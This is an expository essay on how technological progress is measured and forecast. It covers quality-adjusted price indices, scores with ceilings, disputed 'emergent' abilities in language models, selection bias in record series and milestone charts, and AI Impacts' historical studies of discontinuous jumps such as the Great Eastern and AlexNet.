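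Adjustments for quality can be very large. A table of official US figures in another National Academies volume shows that business investment in computers rose only 15% between 1995 and 2002, from $64.6 billion to $74.4 billion. Over the same period, the quality-adjusted price index for computers fell by 80%, so the quantity index rose almost sixfold. It rose this much because statisticians counted a faster computer as a larger quantity, not because companies had six times as many machines. This method is reasonable for heavy calculation but less so for someone who mostly types letters.

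Electricity is a much better case, because a kilowatt-hour boils the same amount of water today as it did in 1950. Even so, Farmer and Lafond note that making generation cleaner and safer has raised the price of power from coal and nuclear plants. Part of that increase paid for less pollution and fewer accidents, but all of it appears as technological decline on a curve of price per kilowatt-hour. The curve also doesn't distinguish solar power at noon from power that is available on a winter evening.

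Farmer and Lafond didn't try to correct their series because it would have been too much work, and dropping every questionable example would have left them with little data. They expected better units to make their forecasts more accurate.

Another approach is to measure a function that many devices can perform. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) applied three functions (storage, transport and transformation) to both information and energy. A functional measure relates a device's output to the resources it uses, as in bits stored per dollar. Magnetic tape, hard disks and memory chips can then share one curve, which can continue after any of them becomes obsolete.

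Koh and Magee compiled more than 100 years of data for each energy function. They found that information technology improved by 19–37% a year and energy technology by 3–13%. They also found no jumps in capability, even when one technology largely replaced another.

I think this last finding is partly a result of the measure. A new device often starts out more expensive per bit than the old one and overtakes it gradually, so the best available figure changes little in the year of the switch. Other qualities can change much more abruptly. People who replaced a laptop's hard disk with flash memory usually got fewer bits for their money, but their files opened far faster and the laptop was more likely to survive a fall. Bits per dollar doesn't measure access speed, durability or power use, just as price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure pollution.

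### Scores with and without a ceiling

Some measures have a maximum, such as a test score, which can't exceed 100% however good the system becomes. Others, such as operations per second, have no obvious limit. The choice between these two kinds of measure can determine whether small AI developers appear to be catching up with large ones.

Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers that both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The small developer keeps its annual training spending constant, while the large developer increases its spending exponentially. Let C be effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and let P(C) be a model's performance. Both developers start at C0. Effective compute grows by a factor of a each year for the small developer and b for the large one, where b > a > 1.

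Their theorem is that if P never falls as compute increases and has an upper limit, the gap in performance eventually disappears:

P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

The proof is short. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both performances approach the same ceiling, and the difference between them approaches zero.

For measures without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly. Provided that P grows regularly enough, the condition is

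P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The double logarithm is the borderline case, because log log(b^t·C0) − log log(a^t·C0) approaches a constant, log(log b / log a), as t grows. Very few useful measures grow more slowly. Raising compute from 10^25 to 10^50 operations only increases its double logarithm (in base 10) from 1.40 to 1.70.

The same test results can produce both kinds of measure. A model that goes from 90% to 99% accuracy gains 9 percentage points, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, so progress flattens on a chart of accuracy. Each step also cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, so log10(1/error), which engineers call the number of nines, rises evenly from 1 to 2 to 3.

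Fogelson and colleagues argue that log(1/error) rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.36, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8, and large developers triple their spending. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of a ≈ 3.8 a year for the small developer and b ≈ 11.4 for the large one, so the small developer adds nines at log a / log b, or about 55%, of the large developer's rate. If both start at 90%, their scores change as follows.

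| Large developer | Small developer | Gap in accuracy | Gap in log10(1/error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |
| 99% | 97.2% | 1.8 points | 0.45 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 0.90 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 points | 1.35 |

The gap in accuracy opens and then closes, while the gap in log10(1/error) keeps growing. The more useful measure depends on the application. If a shop's chatbot answers 99.2% of questions correctly, few owners would pay much more for 99.9%. But a company that runs a billion automated transactions would have 8 million errors at 99.2% accuracy and 1 million at 99.9%.

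In chess, small developers have already caught up by one measure, the win rate against humans. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power hardly changes that rate. Extra power can still matter a great deal when programs play each other. Similarly, an AI model's success rate on one-hour tasks cannot exceed 100%, but its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, has no upper limit.

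The theorem gives no date for convergence, and the gap can grow for years first. It also assumes that small developers keep receiving better hardware and algorithms, which would happen more slowly if the leading companies kept their methods secret. The theorem is mainly useful as a warning that when two developers' test scores converge near 100%, this is weak evidence that their abilities are becoming equal, because the test's ceiling alone could explain it.

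### Apparent jumps in AI abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities of language models were emergent. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition: such an ability "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose well above chance. This worried forecasters because it suggested that they might not be able to foresee what larger models could do by testing small ones.

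Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten characters and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each character right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p^10. That chance is 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. Someone who looked only at the final scores would see almost no change as p rose from 20% to 60%, and then what looked like a sudden new ability.

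A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score z = a·log s + b, where s is the model's scale. The score rises smoothly with scale, but if a test records only whether z exceeds a threshold, the result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues re-plotted existing results using continuous measures such as cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth across several model families. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might remain.

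Later researchers have disputed how much this explains. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who define emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss, which are worse at predicting text, and present in models with lower loss. The review also cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Their objection would apply even if the jump in the score were real.

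*Evidence of Phase Transitions* poses a more direct challenge because it found abrupt changes in small language models on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these changes. The result shows that real jumps are possible, but not that the ones reported in 2022 were real, because a sudden change in the words a small model uses is quite different from a sudden ability to do arithmetic. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

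The scoring explanation seems right for many of the original examples, but all-or-nothing scores can still be useful. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so someone who needs phone numbers should count only perfect ones. A forecaster should also look at the continuous measure, because it can show improvement long before the first perfect answer.

### A faster algorithm that saves almost nothing

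A new algorithm can have a lower order of growth, which is Sherry and Thompson's test for an improvement, and still save very little work. Take, for example, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, known as all-pairs shortest paths. The standard method, which dates from 1962, takes a number of steps proportional to n³ for n points. Later methods were faster, but none lowered the exponent of 3 for general networks, and many theorists came to believe that nobody could.

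*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the best known exponent for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) to 2.9995 in October 2026, using an algorithm discovered by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. This major theoretical result refuted a hypothesis that researchers had used to argue that many other problems were hard, and it led to faster algorithms for some of them. A chart of the exponent stays flat for more than sixty years, then drops suddenly.

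The saving at practical sizes is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new method reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0005. For a network of one million points, this is

1,000,000^0.0005 = 10^0.003 ≈ 1.007

or a saving of about 0.7%. Farmer and Lafond's cost curves would barely register a change that small, and Sherry and Thompson's formula would give the same factor of 1.007 at this problem size. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be 2^2000, a number with 603 digits. The constant factors make things worse, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe them as "enormous".

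Ten days later, Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, lowered the exponent to 2.9964, which would save about 5% at one million points. In November, Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, lowered it to about 2.9930, which would raise the saving to about 9%. These figures also ignore constant factors. Essayag and Zabokritskiy's algorithm uses its fast routine only for extremely large networks and slower calculations otherwise, so a delivery company planning its routes would gain nothing from it.

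## Choosing the data points: records, failures and missing values

The falling exponents for all-pairs shortest paths form a record series, because an algorithm with a higher exponent would not have changed the chart. Many progress curves are also record series, so part of the improvement they show can come from people making more attempts, even if a typical attempt is no better than before.

### Records without progress

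The tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, even if city people are no taller on average. A larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. The same is true of computers and AI models. Suppose the logarithm of every system's performance is drawn from one unchanging normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The expected record then depends only on the number of systems.

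| Systems so far | Expected record, in standard deviations above the mean | Record compared with a typical system | Expected number of records set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 times | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 times | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 42 times | 7.5 |

Increasing the number of systems from 10 to 100 raises the record about threefold but does not change the typical system. If a field released ten such systems a year, the record would triple between the end of the first year and the end of the tenth. That is growth of 13% a year, about twice the median rate for Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series, without any progress in the underlying technology.

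The effect weakens with time. At ten systems a year, the next 2.3-fold gain would take another 90 years, so the curve would flatten even on a logarithmic chart. Rapid growth in the number of systems delays the flattening, and can keep the line straight if exceptional systems are more common than a bell curve implies.

An analyst can use the last column of the table to check for real progress. If nothing is improving, the kth system has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of records among n systems is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For 100 systems this is about five. If 30 of the 100 set records, the field is almost certainly improving. This check is only possible if the data also include the 70 systems that didn't set records.

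Keeping only records also favours upward measurement errors. A result that is too high by accident can become the record and hide genuine records below it, whereas one that is too low is just left out.

The record is still the right quantity when one success is enough, as with finding a flaw in banking software, or when everyone can copy the best result, as with a published algorithm. In these cases the threefold gain from extra attempts is real, but it will continue only if the number of attempts keeps growing. A record can also outlast the product that set it. A chart of record airliner speeds shows no drop after 2003, when Concorde was retired.

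### Joining the winners of each era

Charts of computing over the past century or more combine mechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers and chips in one curve. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil wrote that each dot on such a chart represents a product with its own history of investment, competition and bankruptcy. He found it remarkable that these histories produced such a smooth line, which he called a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology.

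Some of the smoothness comes from plotting only the winners. In the bell-curve example, the best of 100 systems has a standard deviation of only about 0.43, compared with 1 for a single system. Joining the winners into one line also hides the slow parts of each S-curve, because a new technology enters the chart only when it beats the old one, and the chart then leaves out the old one's later plateau. The line can be a fair history of the best computing available, but it is poor evidence about how long any one technology will keep improving or whether a successor will arrive in time.

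The sources listed for Kurzweil's century-long chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, are largely online chronologies and histories of computers. Chronologies tend to record firsts and famous machines. Approaches that never reached a working product usually leave no data point. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable digital computer in the nineteenth century, but nobody built it in his lifetime.

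Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a broader sample of 253 devices. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at one. He measured early machines by the time they took to add numbers, mid-century computers mainly by formulas that combined speed with memory, and recent ones by suites of test programs. Linking these measures into one index could build up large errors over a trillionfold increase, so he checked the index by having a modern computer do long runs of simple arithmetic. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test and 410 billion times as fast according to the index.

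Computing power grew about two-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the growth came after the early 1940s, and a statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944. Even after 1944, the cost of computation did not fall steadily.

| Period | Continuous rate at which the cost of computation fell |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year |
| 1945–1955 | 45% a year |
| 1955–1965 | 43% a year |
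| 1965–1975 | 36% a year |
| 1975–1985 | 22% a year |
| 1985–1995 | 74% a year |
| 1995–2006 | 61% a year |

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found faster-than-exponential growth in a different dataset. They used six of Koh and Magee's series on information technology, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set records and fitted the curve

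log y(t) = (1/λ)·log(1 + λ(α + βt))

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the curve's level and slope. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. When λ is negative, doubling times shrink and performance would become infinite at a finite date. The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series. But two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well, and the uncertainty about the date of the supposed infinity was too large for it to mean anything.

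Selection can't explain the break Nordhaus found. He had only 32 technologies from before 1940, and considered the data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Published estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three. Even so, the median device of the 1950s was about 6,600 times as powerful as the median device of 1900–1939. Including ten times as many machines might raise a record threefold, but it wouldn't systematically raise a median. A threefold bias is trivial compared with a 6,600-fold difference, though it would be serious in a five-year series that rises tenfold.

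It is harder to tell whether growth since then has accelerated smoothly or in steps, and a few missing machines could change the answer. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They estimate the position of the break from the data, which removes one human judgement but not the judgements made in producing the data.

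A median can change because the mix of devices in the sample changes. In Nordhaus's table, the median computer's fast memory halved between the 1970s and the 1980s, probably because small personal computers had entered the sample. Record performance, set by the world's fastest supercomputer, grew by 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, while the median device in Nordhaus's sample improved by about 44% a year between the 1990s and 2000–2006. Nordhaus thought the supercomputers' results probably reflected some tuning to the test. Supercomputers also cost far more per calculation than a personal computer.

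### Kurzweil's accelerating milestones

Kurzweil's *Chart Countdown to Singularity* plots major events by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. The chart's source list cites scientific papers on topics such as the earliest traces of life. These papers help to date the events, but they can't show which events to plot.

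In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in 40,000 years of human history, with the intervals between notable events shrinking towards zero within a few decades. He then asked whether this pattern was just a by-product of how people remember the past. A later essay, *2006* (2007), suggests that people and history books generally give equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back.

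This rule has a precise consequence. Suppose a historian picks one event from 100 years ago, one from 200, one from 400, and so on. An event x years ago is then followed by the next one after x/2 years, so the apparent rate of change is

events per year = 2/x

The rate rises towards infinity at the moment the historian is writing, even if important events have always happened equally often.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev fitted one of Kurzweil's milestone series and obtained almost the same formula, 2.054/(2029 − t) events per year, where t is the calendar year. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.999). He took this as evidence of a real regularity in evolution and history, although he expected change to slow around 2029. The memory rule would produce the same curve but with an end date near 2000, when the list was made. In a series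 that covers billions of years, only the last few milestones can distinguish the two curves.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, responded to the charge of personal bias by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. If one person's taste had created the pattern, other people's lists should not have shown it. This is a reasonable reply to that charge, but it does not address Schmidhuber's objection, which concerns a habit that all the list-makers may share. Korotayev's supporting evidence has the same weakness. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list independently and got an end date of 2027, but he was writing at almost the same time, so the memory rule would also predict similar dates. A list from 1900 would be a better test. An end date near 2030 would suggest that the acceleration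 is real, while one near 1900 would favor memory as the explanation.

The fifteen lists are also less independent than they seem. Nearly all come from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). Theodore Modis, a forecaster trained in physics, had first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics said the choice could be biased, he gathered twelve lists by others and added one of his own, which the twelve had influenced. He wrote his own list partly because only one of the twelve, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the twentieth century. The lists therefore support one another mostly about the distant past, and the part of the curve that forecasters extend depends heavily on Modis.

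Much of the acceleration in Sagan's list comes from its format, which switches to smaller units of time as it nears the present. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. From 570 million to 41 million years ago, his events are nearly all about 40 million years apart, or one per day. For most of the last 3,400 years, they are 400 to 500 years apart, or one per second. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling time slots instead of following the spacing of events.

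### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis used the combined lists to argue that change was about to slow down. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, which gives

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the common importance and ΔT is the time to the next milestone. Nobody measured complexity directly. Halving a gap doubles the estimated complexity, so a list that covers recent history in finer detail automatically shows more of it.

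He fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve derived from logistic growth to 28 combined milestones. The exponential curve kept rising, while the bell-shaped curve peaked around 1990 and fitted somewhat better. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he pointed out that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. The bell-shaped curve had predicted the next one around 2033.

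Modis also decided what counted as a milestone, so this test is less clean than it sounds. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalled someone telling him he should have included Facebook. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones from the domestication of fire onwards and combines AI, big data and social media into one, dated 2023. The previous milestone, which includes the internet, is dated 1995, so the gap is 28 years. If social media had its own milestone in, say, 2006, the gap would be 11 years and the complexity credited to the internet would be about 2.5 times as large.

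Modis acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective and says he checked his with Nobel laureates and other reputable sources. He also argues that his newer list covers too short a period for people to have forgotten its greatest events. That is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't settle whether social media and AI are one milestone or two.

### Huebner's declining count

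The physicist Jonathan Huebner also counted historical events but concluded that innovation had been declining for more than a century. For *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from one reference book, Bunch and Hellemans' *The History of Science and Technology*. He divided the number of events per year by world population and fitted a curve, which peaked in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit.

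The book lists more innovations for the twentieth century than for the nineteenth. The rate per person fell because world population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000. A book that gave the same number of entries to both years would show a 73% decline, and editors have no reason to lengthen their books in proportion to population.

Huebner's most dramatic forecast was that innovation per person would fall below its highest Dark Ages rate in 2024. That rate was three important innovations a year per billion people, which amounts to 24 a year in a world of eight billion but fewer than one in a medieval world of 250 million. Even if the forecast had come true, people in 2024 would have seen far more innovation than people in the Dark Ages did. Modis, meanwhile, dated his AI milestone to 2023.

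In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), also available in The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil called Huebner's list of events arbitrary. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's own milestones. In the same article, Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation instead. Analysts would then not have to decide which inventions are important, but they would still have to choose the capabilities.

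According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Woodley (2012) found that Huebner's rates correlate at about 0.85 to 0.87 with indices based on two other reference works, so his numbers are not peculiar to one book. But all of these works depend on what their authors thought worth including, so they may share the same biases. Such biases can raise or lower the count for recent decades. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, which suggests finer coverage of recent decades, but an author writing in 2004 could also have missed inventions from the 1990s that had yet to prove important.

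Huebner also counted US patents per US resident, which avoids the problem of world population. The rate peaked around 1915 and had halved by 1985, but Reason (2005) noted that by 1999 it had recovered to 75% of the peak. A recovery that large is hard to reconcile with a technology nearing its limit, though changes in what people choose to patent could have affected both the fall and the recovery.

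### Which way missing values tilt a curve

Missing points change a slope only if they are unevenly spread over time. Suppose that the true average of log performance at time t is m(t), and that missing points shift the observed average by b(t). A straight line fitted to the observed averages has a slope of

slope of m(t) + slope of b(t)

If b(t) is constant, the whole line moves up or down and the growth rate stays the same. The table shows what happens when the missing points are concentrated at one end.

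| Missing points | Growth of the average | Growth of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Early failures | Looks too slow | Unaffected |
| Early record-holders | Looks too fast | Looks too fast |
| Best recent results, not yet reported | Looks too slow | Looks too slow |
| Ordinary recent results, not yet reported | Looks too fast | Usually unaffected |
| Best recent results, kept secret | Looks too slow | Looks too slow |

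The inventor of a bad calculating machine in 1880 had little reason to publish its speed. If later failures are better documented, the average speed for early machines is too high and progress looks slower than it was. Failures don't affect a series that tracks only record speeds, but leaving them out hides how many attempts each success took. A forecaster may then be too confident that the next approach will work.

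Because their data were incomplete, Nagy and colleagues saw an advantage in using records, which required them to follow only the best machines. This works if the missing machines set no records. A missing record-holder from the nineteenth century would make the curve start too low and rise too fast.

Late reporting can create a false slowdown. Suppose a record doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, but nobody has yet reported the last result. An analyst who assumes the record is still 8 and fits a line to all five years will get a doubling time of 15 months instead of 12. Ending the series at the last complete year would avoid the error. Estimates of average performance can instead be biased upward, because companies may announce their best results immediately and publish the ordinary ones months later, or never.

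Undisclosed figures are harder to deal with because waiting may not help. If companies stop disclosing the training compute of their largest AI models, the remaining data will understate growth. Filling the gaps by extending the old trend would make that trend look better supported than it is.

The same missing value can also bias a curve in opposite directions, depending on when the curve is drawn. British codebreakers began using Colossus, an early electronic computer, in 1944, and the government kept it secret until the 1970s. A chart made in 1945 without Colossus would have made recent progress in computing look too slow. A chart of postwar computing made in 1970 would have been missing a point at its beginning, so progress since the war would have looked too fast.

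## Testing whether a jump is real

A missing record can also create a jump that never happened. If a machine twice as fast as its predecessors is missing from the historical record, a successor that was only slightly faster will seem to have doubled the speed by itself. A discontinuity is a jump well ahead of the earlier trend. Forecasters want to know how often real ones occur, because an AI system that leapt far ahead of expectations would leave little time to prepare. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) addresses this question with historical cases that AI Impacts, a small research group, collected over about five years.

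### From a suggestion to a number of years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started by collecting about ninety suggested examples of jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched for images of abrupt graphs. By the end of 2019, they had not finished with about fifty of the suggestions.

Next, the researchers chose a measure. A new cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what the cleaned cotton costs, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. They avoided measures such as how much seltzer one shop delivered to a researcher's street, which would jump for uninteresting reasons.

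They then estimated the trend before each data point. They assumed it was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they used the average rate between two earlier points instead of a line of best fit. After a sudden improvement they kept the old trend, and they switched to a faster one only after two sudden improvements in a row.

Finally, they converted each improvement into years of earlier progress. For a straight-line trend, the size of the discontinuity is

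D = (y2 − y1)/r − (t2 − t1)

where y1 and y2 are the previous and new values, t1 and t2 are their dates, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of earlier progress, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, ln(y2/y1) replaces the difference and the growth rate μ replaces r. If the same measure had been growing by a third of a percent a year, the jump would be 81 years. The researchers recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

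Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a record stands for a century and someone then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero, although the jump would surprise anyone used to the old record.

The formula produces a result even when there is hardly any earlier trend. Columbus crossed the Atlantic faster on his second voyage than on his first, which AI Impacts measured as a discontinuity of 1,465 years. The researchers' explanations were chance, a more experienced crew and the fact that Columbus was trying to reach the Americas this time. Cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of trend, possibly because nobody knows about earlier machines.

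One way to deal with such gaps is to ask what a missing record could have been. The researchers found no transatlantic speed records for the fifteen years before Concorde's in 1973, but an ordinary jet of a 1965 design set a subsonic record in 1979. Even if a similar jet had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear break from a well-established trend, and the group called the clear breaks robust.

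### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), one of the project's main authors, summarised the results for 37 trends, though the project page counts 38. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years, and five produced robust ones of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

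The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Some famous inventions are missing. Penicillin, for example, caused no sudden departure from the trend in American syphilis deaths.

Many of the jumps depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The telegraph cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

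Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. This share is probably too high to use as a base rate for new technologies, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. AI Impacts warns that the collection is probably "heavily skewed in favor of having more large discontinuities" and suggests treating the results as a loose upper bound. The true rate could still be higher, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history.

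The 32% also depends on the length of the trends, since a 4,000-year record has more chances to include a jump than a 40-year one. On average, the trends had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, the chance of one in a 30-year forecast would be about 3%, even before correcting for how the researchers found their cases.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere studied an unusually large ship because someone had told him about it. He warned that a case chosen for being surprising is weak evidence of how common such cases are, and he thought that going through a general list might work better.

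He later tried this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would prove large and robust if someone investigated them thoroughly. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%.

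A researcher from the larger project replied that the two samples measure different stages of one search. The search starts with all technologies and narrows to those someone suggests, then to those that still look promising after a quick check, and finally to those whose data show a large robust jump. The 32% is the share of promising cases that had such a jump, whereas the Wikipedia sample estimates the share of all technologies that would look promising. On this reading, about 0.24 × 0.32, or 8%, of all technologies have a large robust jump. This matches the lower estimate only because the assumed third is close to 32%.

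The larger project had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big discontinuities, but the project had found jumps in only three. This is a reason to be cautious about one person's judgement, although some of the others may have jumped on a measure that nobody had data for. He acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

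The project researcher also told him that some of his entries, such as robotics, covered many technologies, so a jump somewhere in them was unsurprising. Others, such as condoms, were much narrower. He split his list to check, and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones.

The range of 8% to 24% comes from using a stricter or looser definition of a jump. It doesn't include uncertainty about the judgements or the list, so the true range is wider. Both figures may also be too high, because technologies that changed suddenly are probably more likely to appear in a history of technology.

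### The Great Eastern

The ship in the earlier study was the SS Great Eastern, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. At its launch in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long series for the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This was a reasonable substitute, because three years before the launch, the world's largest ship had been only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

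If the navy's ships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But their growth had been speeding up, and a hyperbola also fitted the data well:

tonnage = [A/(T − t)]^(1/3)

Here t is the year, A is a constant, and T is about 1869, when the curve reaches infinity. Since the curve reaches every ship size by 1869, a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead of it. A ship twice as large as the curve predicted for 1858 would have been 9.6 years ahead, and one a thousand times as large would have been 11 years ahead.

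| Measure of the Great Eastern | Comparison | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage (cargo capacity) | Exponential trend | 416 |
| Displacement (weight) | Exponential trend | 407 |
| Tonnage | Hyperbolic trend | 11 |
| Displacement | Hyperbolic trend | 13 |
| Length | Time until a longer ship appeared | 41 |

Neither curve predicted later ships well. The hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships in 1869, and the exponential predicted nothing as large as the Great Eastern until the twenty-third century. A longer ship appeared in 1899 and one with greater tonnage in 1901. Sempere's figure of 41 years is how long the record for length stood, so it reflects progress after the ship rather than before it. The Great Eastern was also a commercial failure that never filled its holds, so its size showed what engineers could build but not what shipowners would want for the next few decades.

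The size of a jump in records for travelling around the world is just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was about one year ahead of a straight-line trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of a straight-line trend in its logarithm. The logarithm makes more sense because a straight-line trend in travel time soon predicts negative travel times.

### The first flight across the Atlantic

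A trend can also jump because of a rule about what counts. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts calculated that this speed was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend in crossing speeds.

Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before they affected the Atlantic speed record. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, so it didn't enter the series. Once a plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, all the progress since 1903 appeared in the Atlantic record at once. The airspeed record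 itself had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

Missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach a certain speed to cover a given distance. Crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes roughly 7,000 knots, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. This jump could have been predicted from the trend in rocket speeds, but not from Atlantic crossings alone. Similarly, AI test results reported as pass or fail can jump suddenly even when the underlying ability has improved steadily.

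### AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other team in the competition's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead of the trend in its logarithm and six years ahead of the trend in its inverse, all short of the ten-year threshold.

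This is weak evidence that AlexNet wasn't a jump. The competition was only two years old, so the earlier trend consisted of one change, from 2010 to 2011. The threshold was also almost impossible to meet. At the earlier rate, errors would have fallen to zero in about a decade, so even a perfect program would have been only about ten years ahead on the plain error rate.

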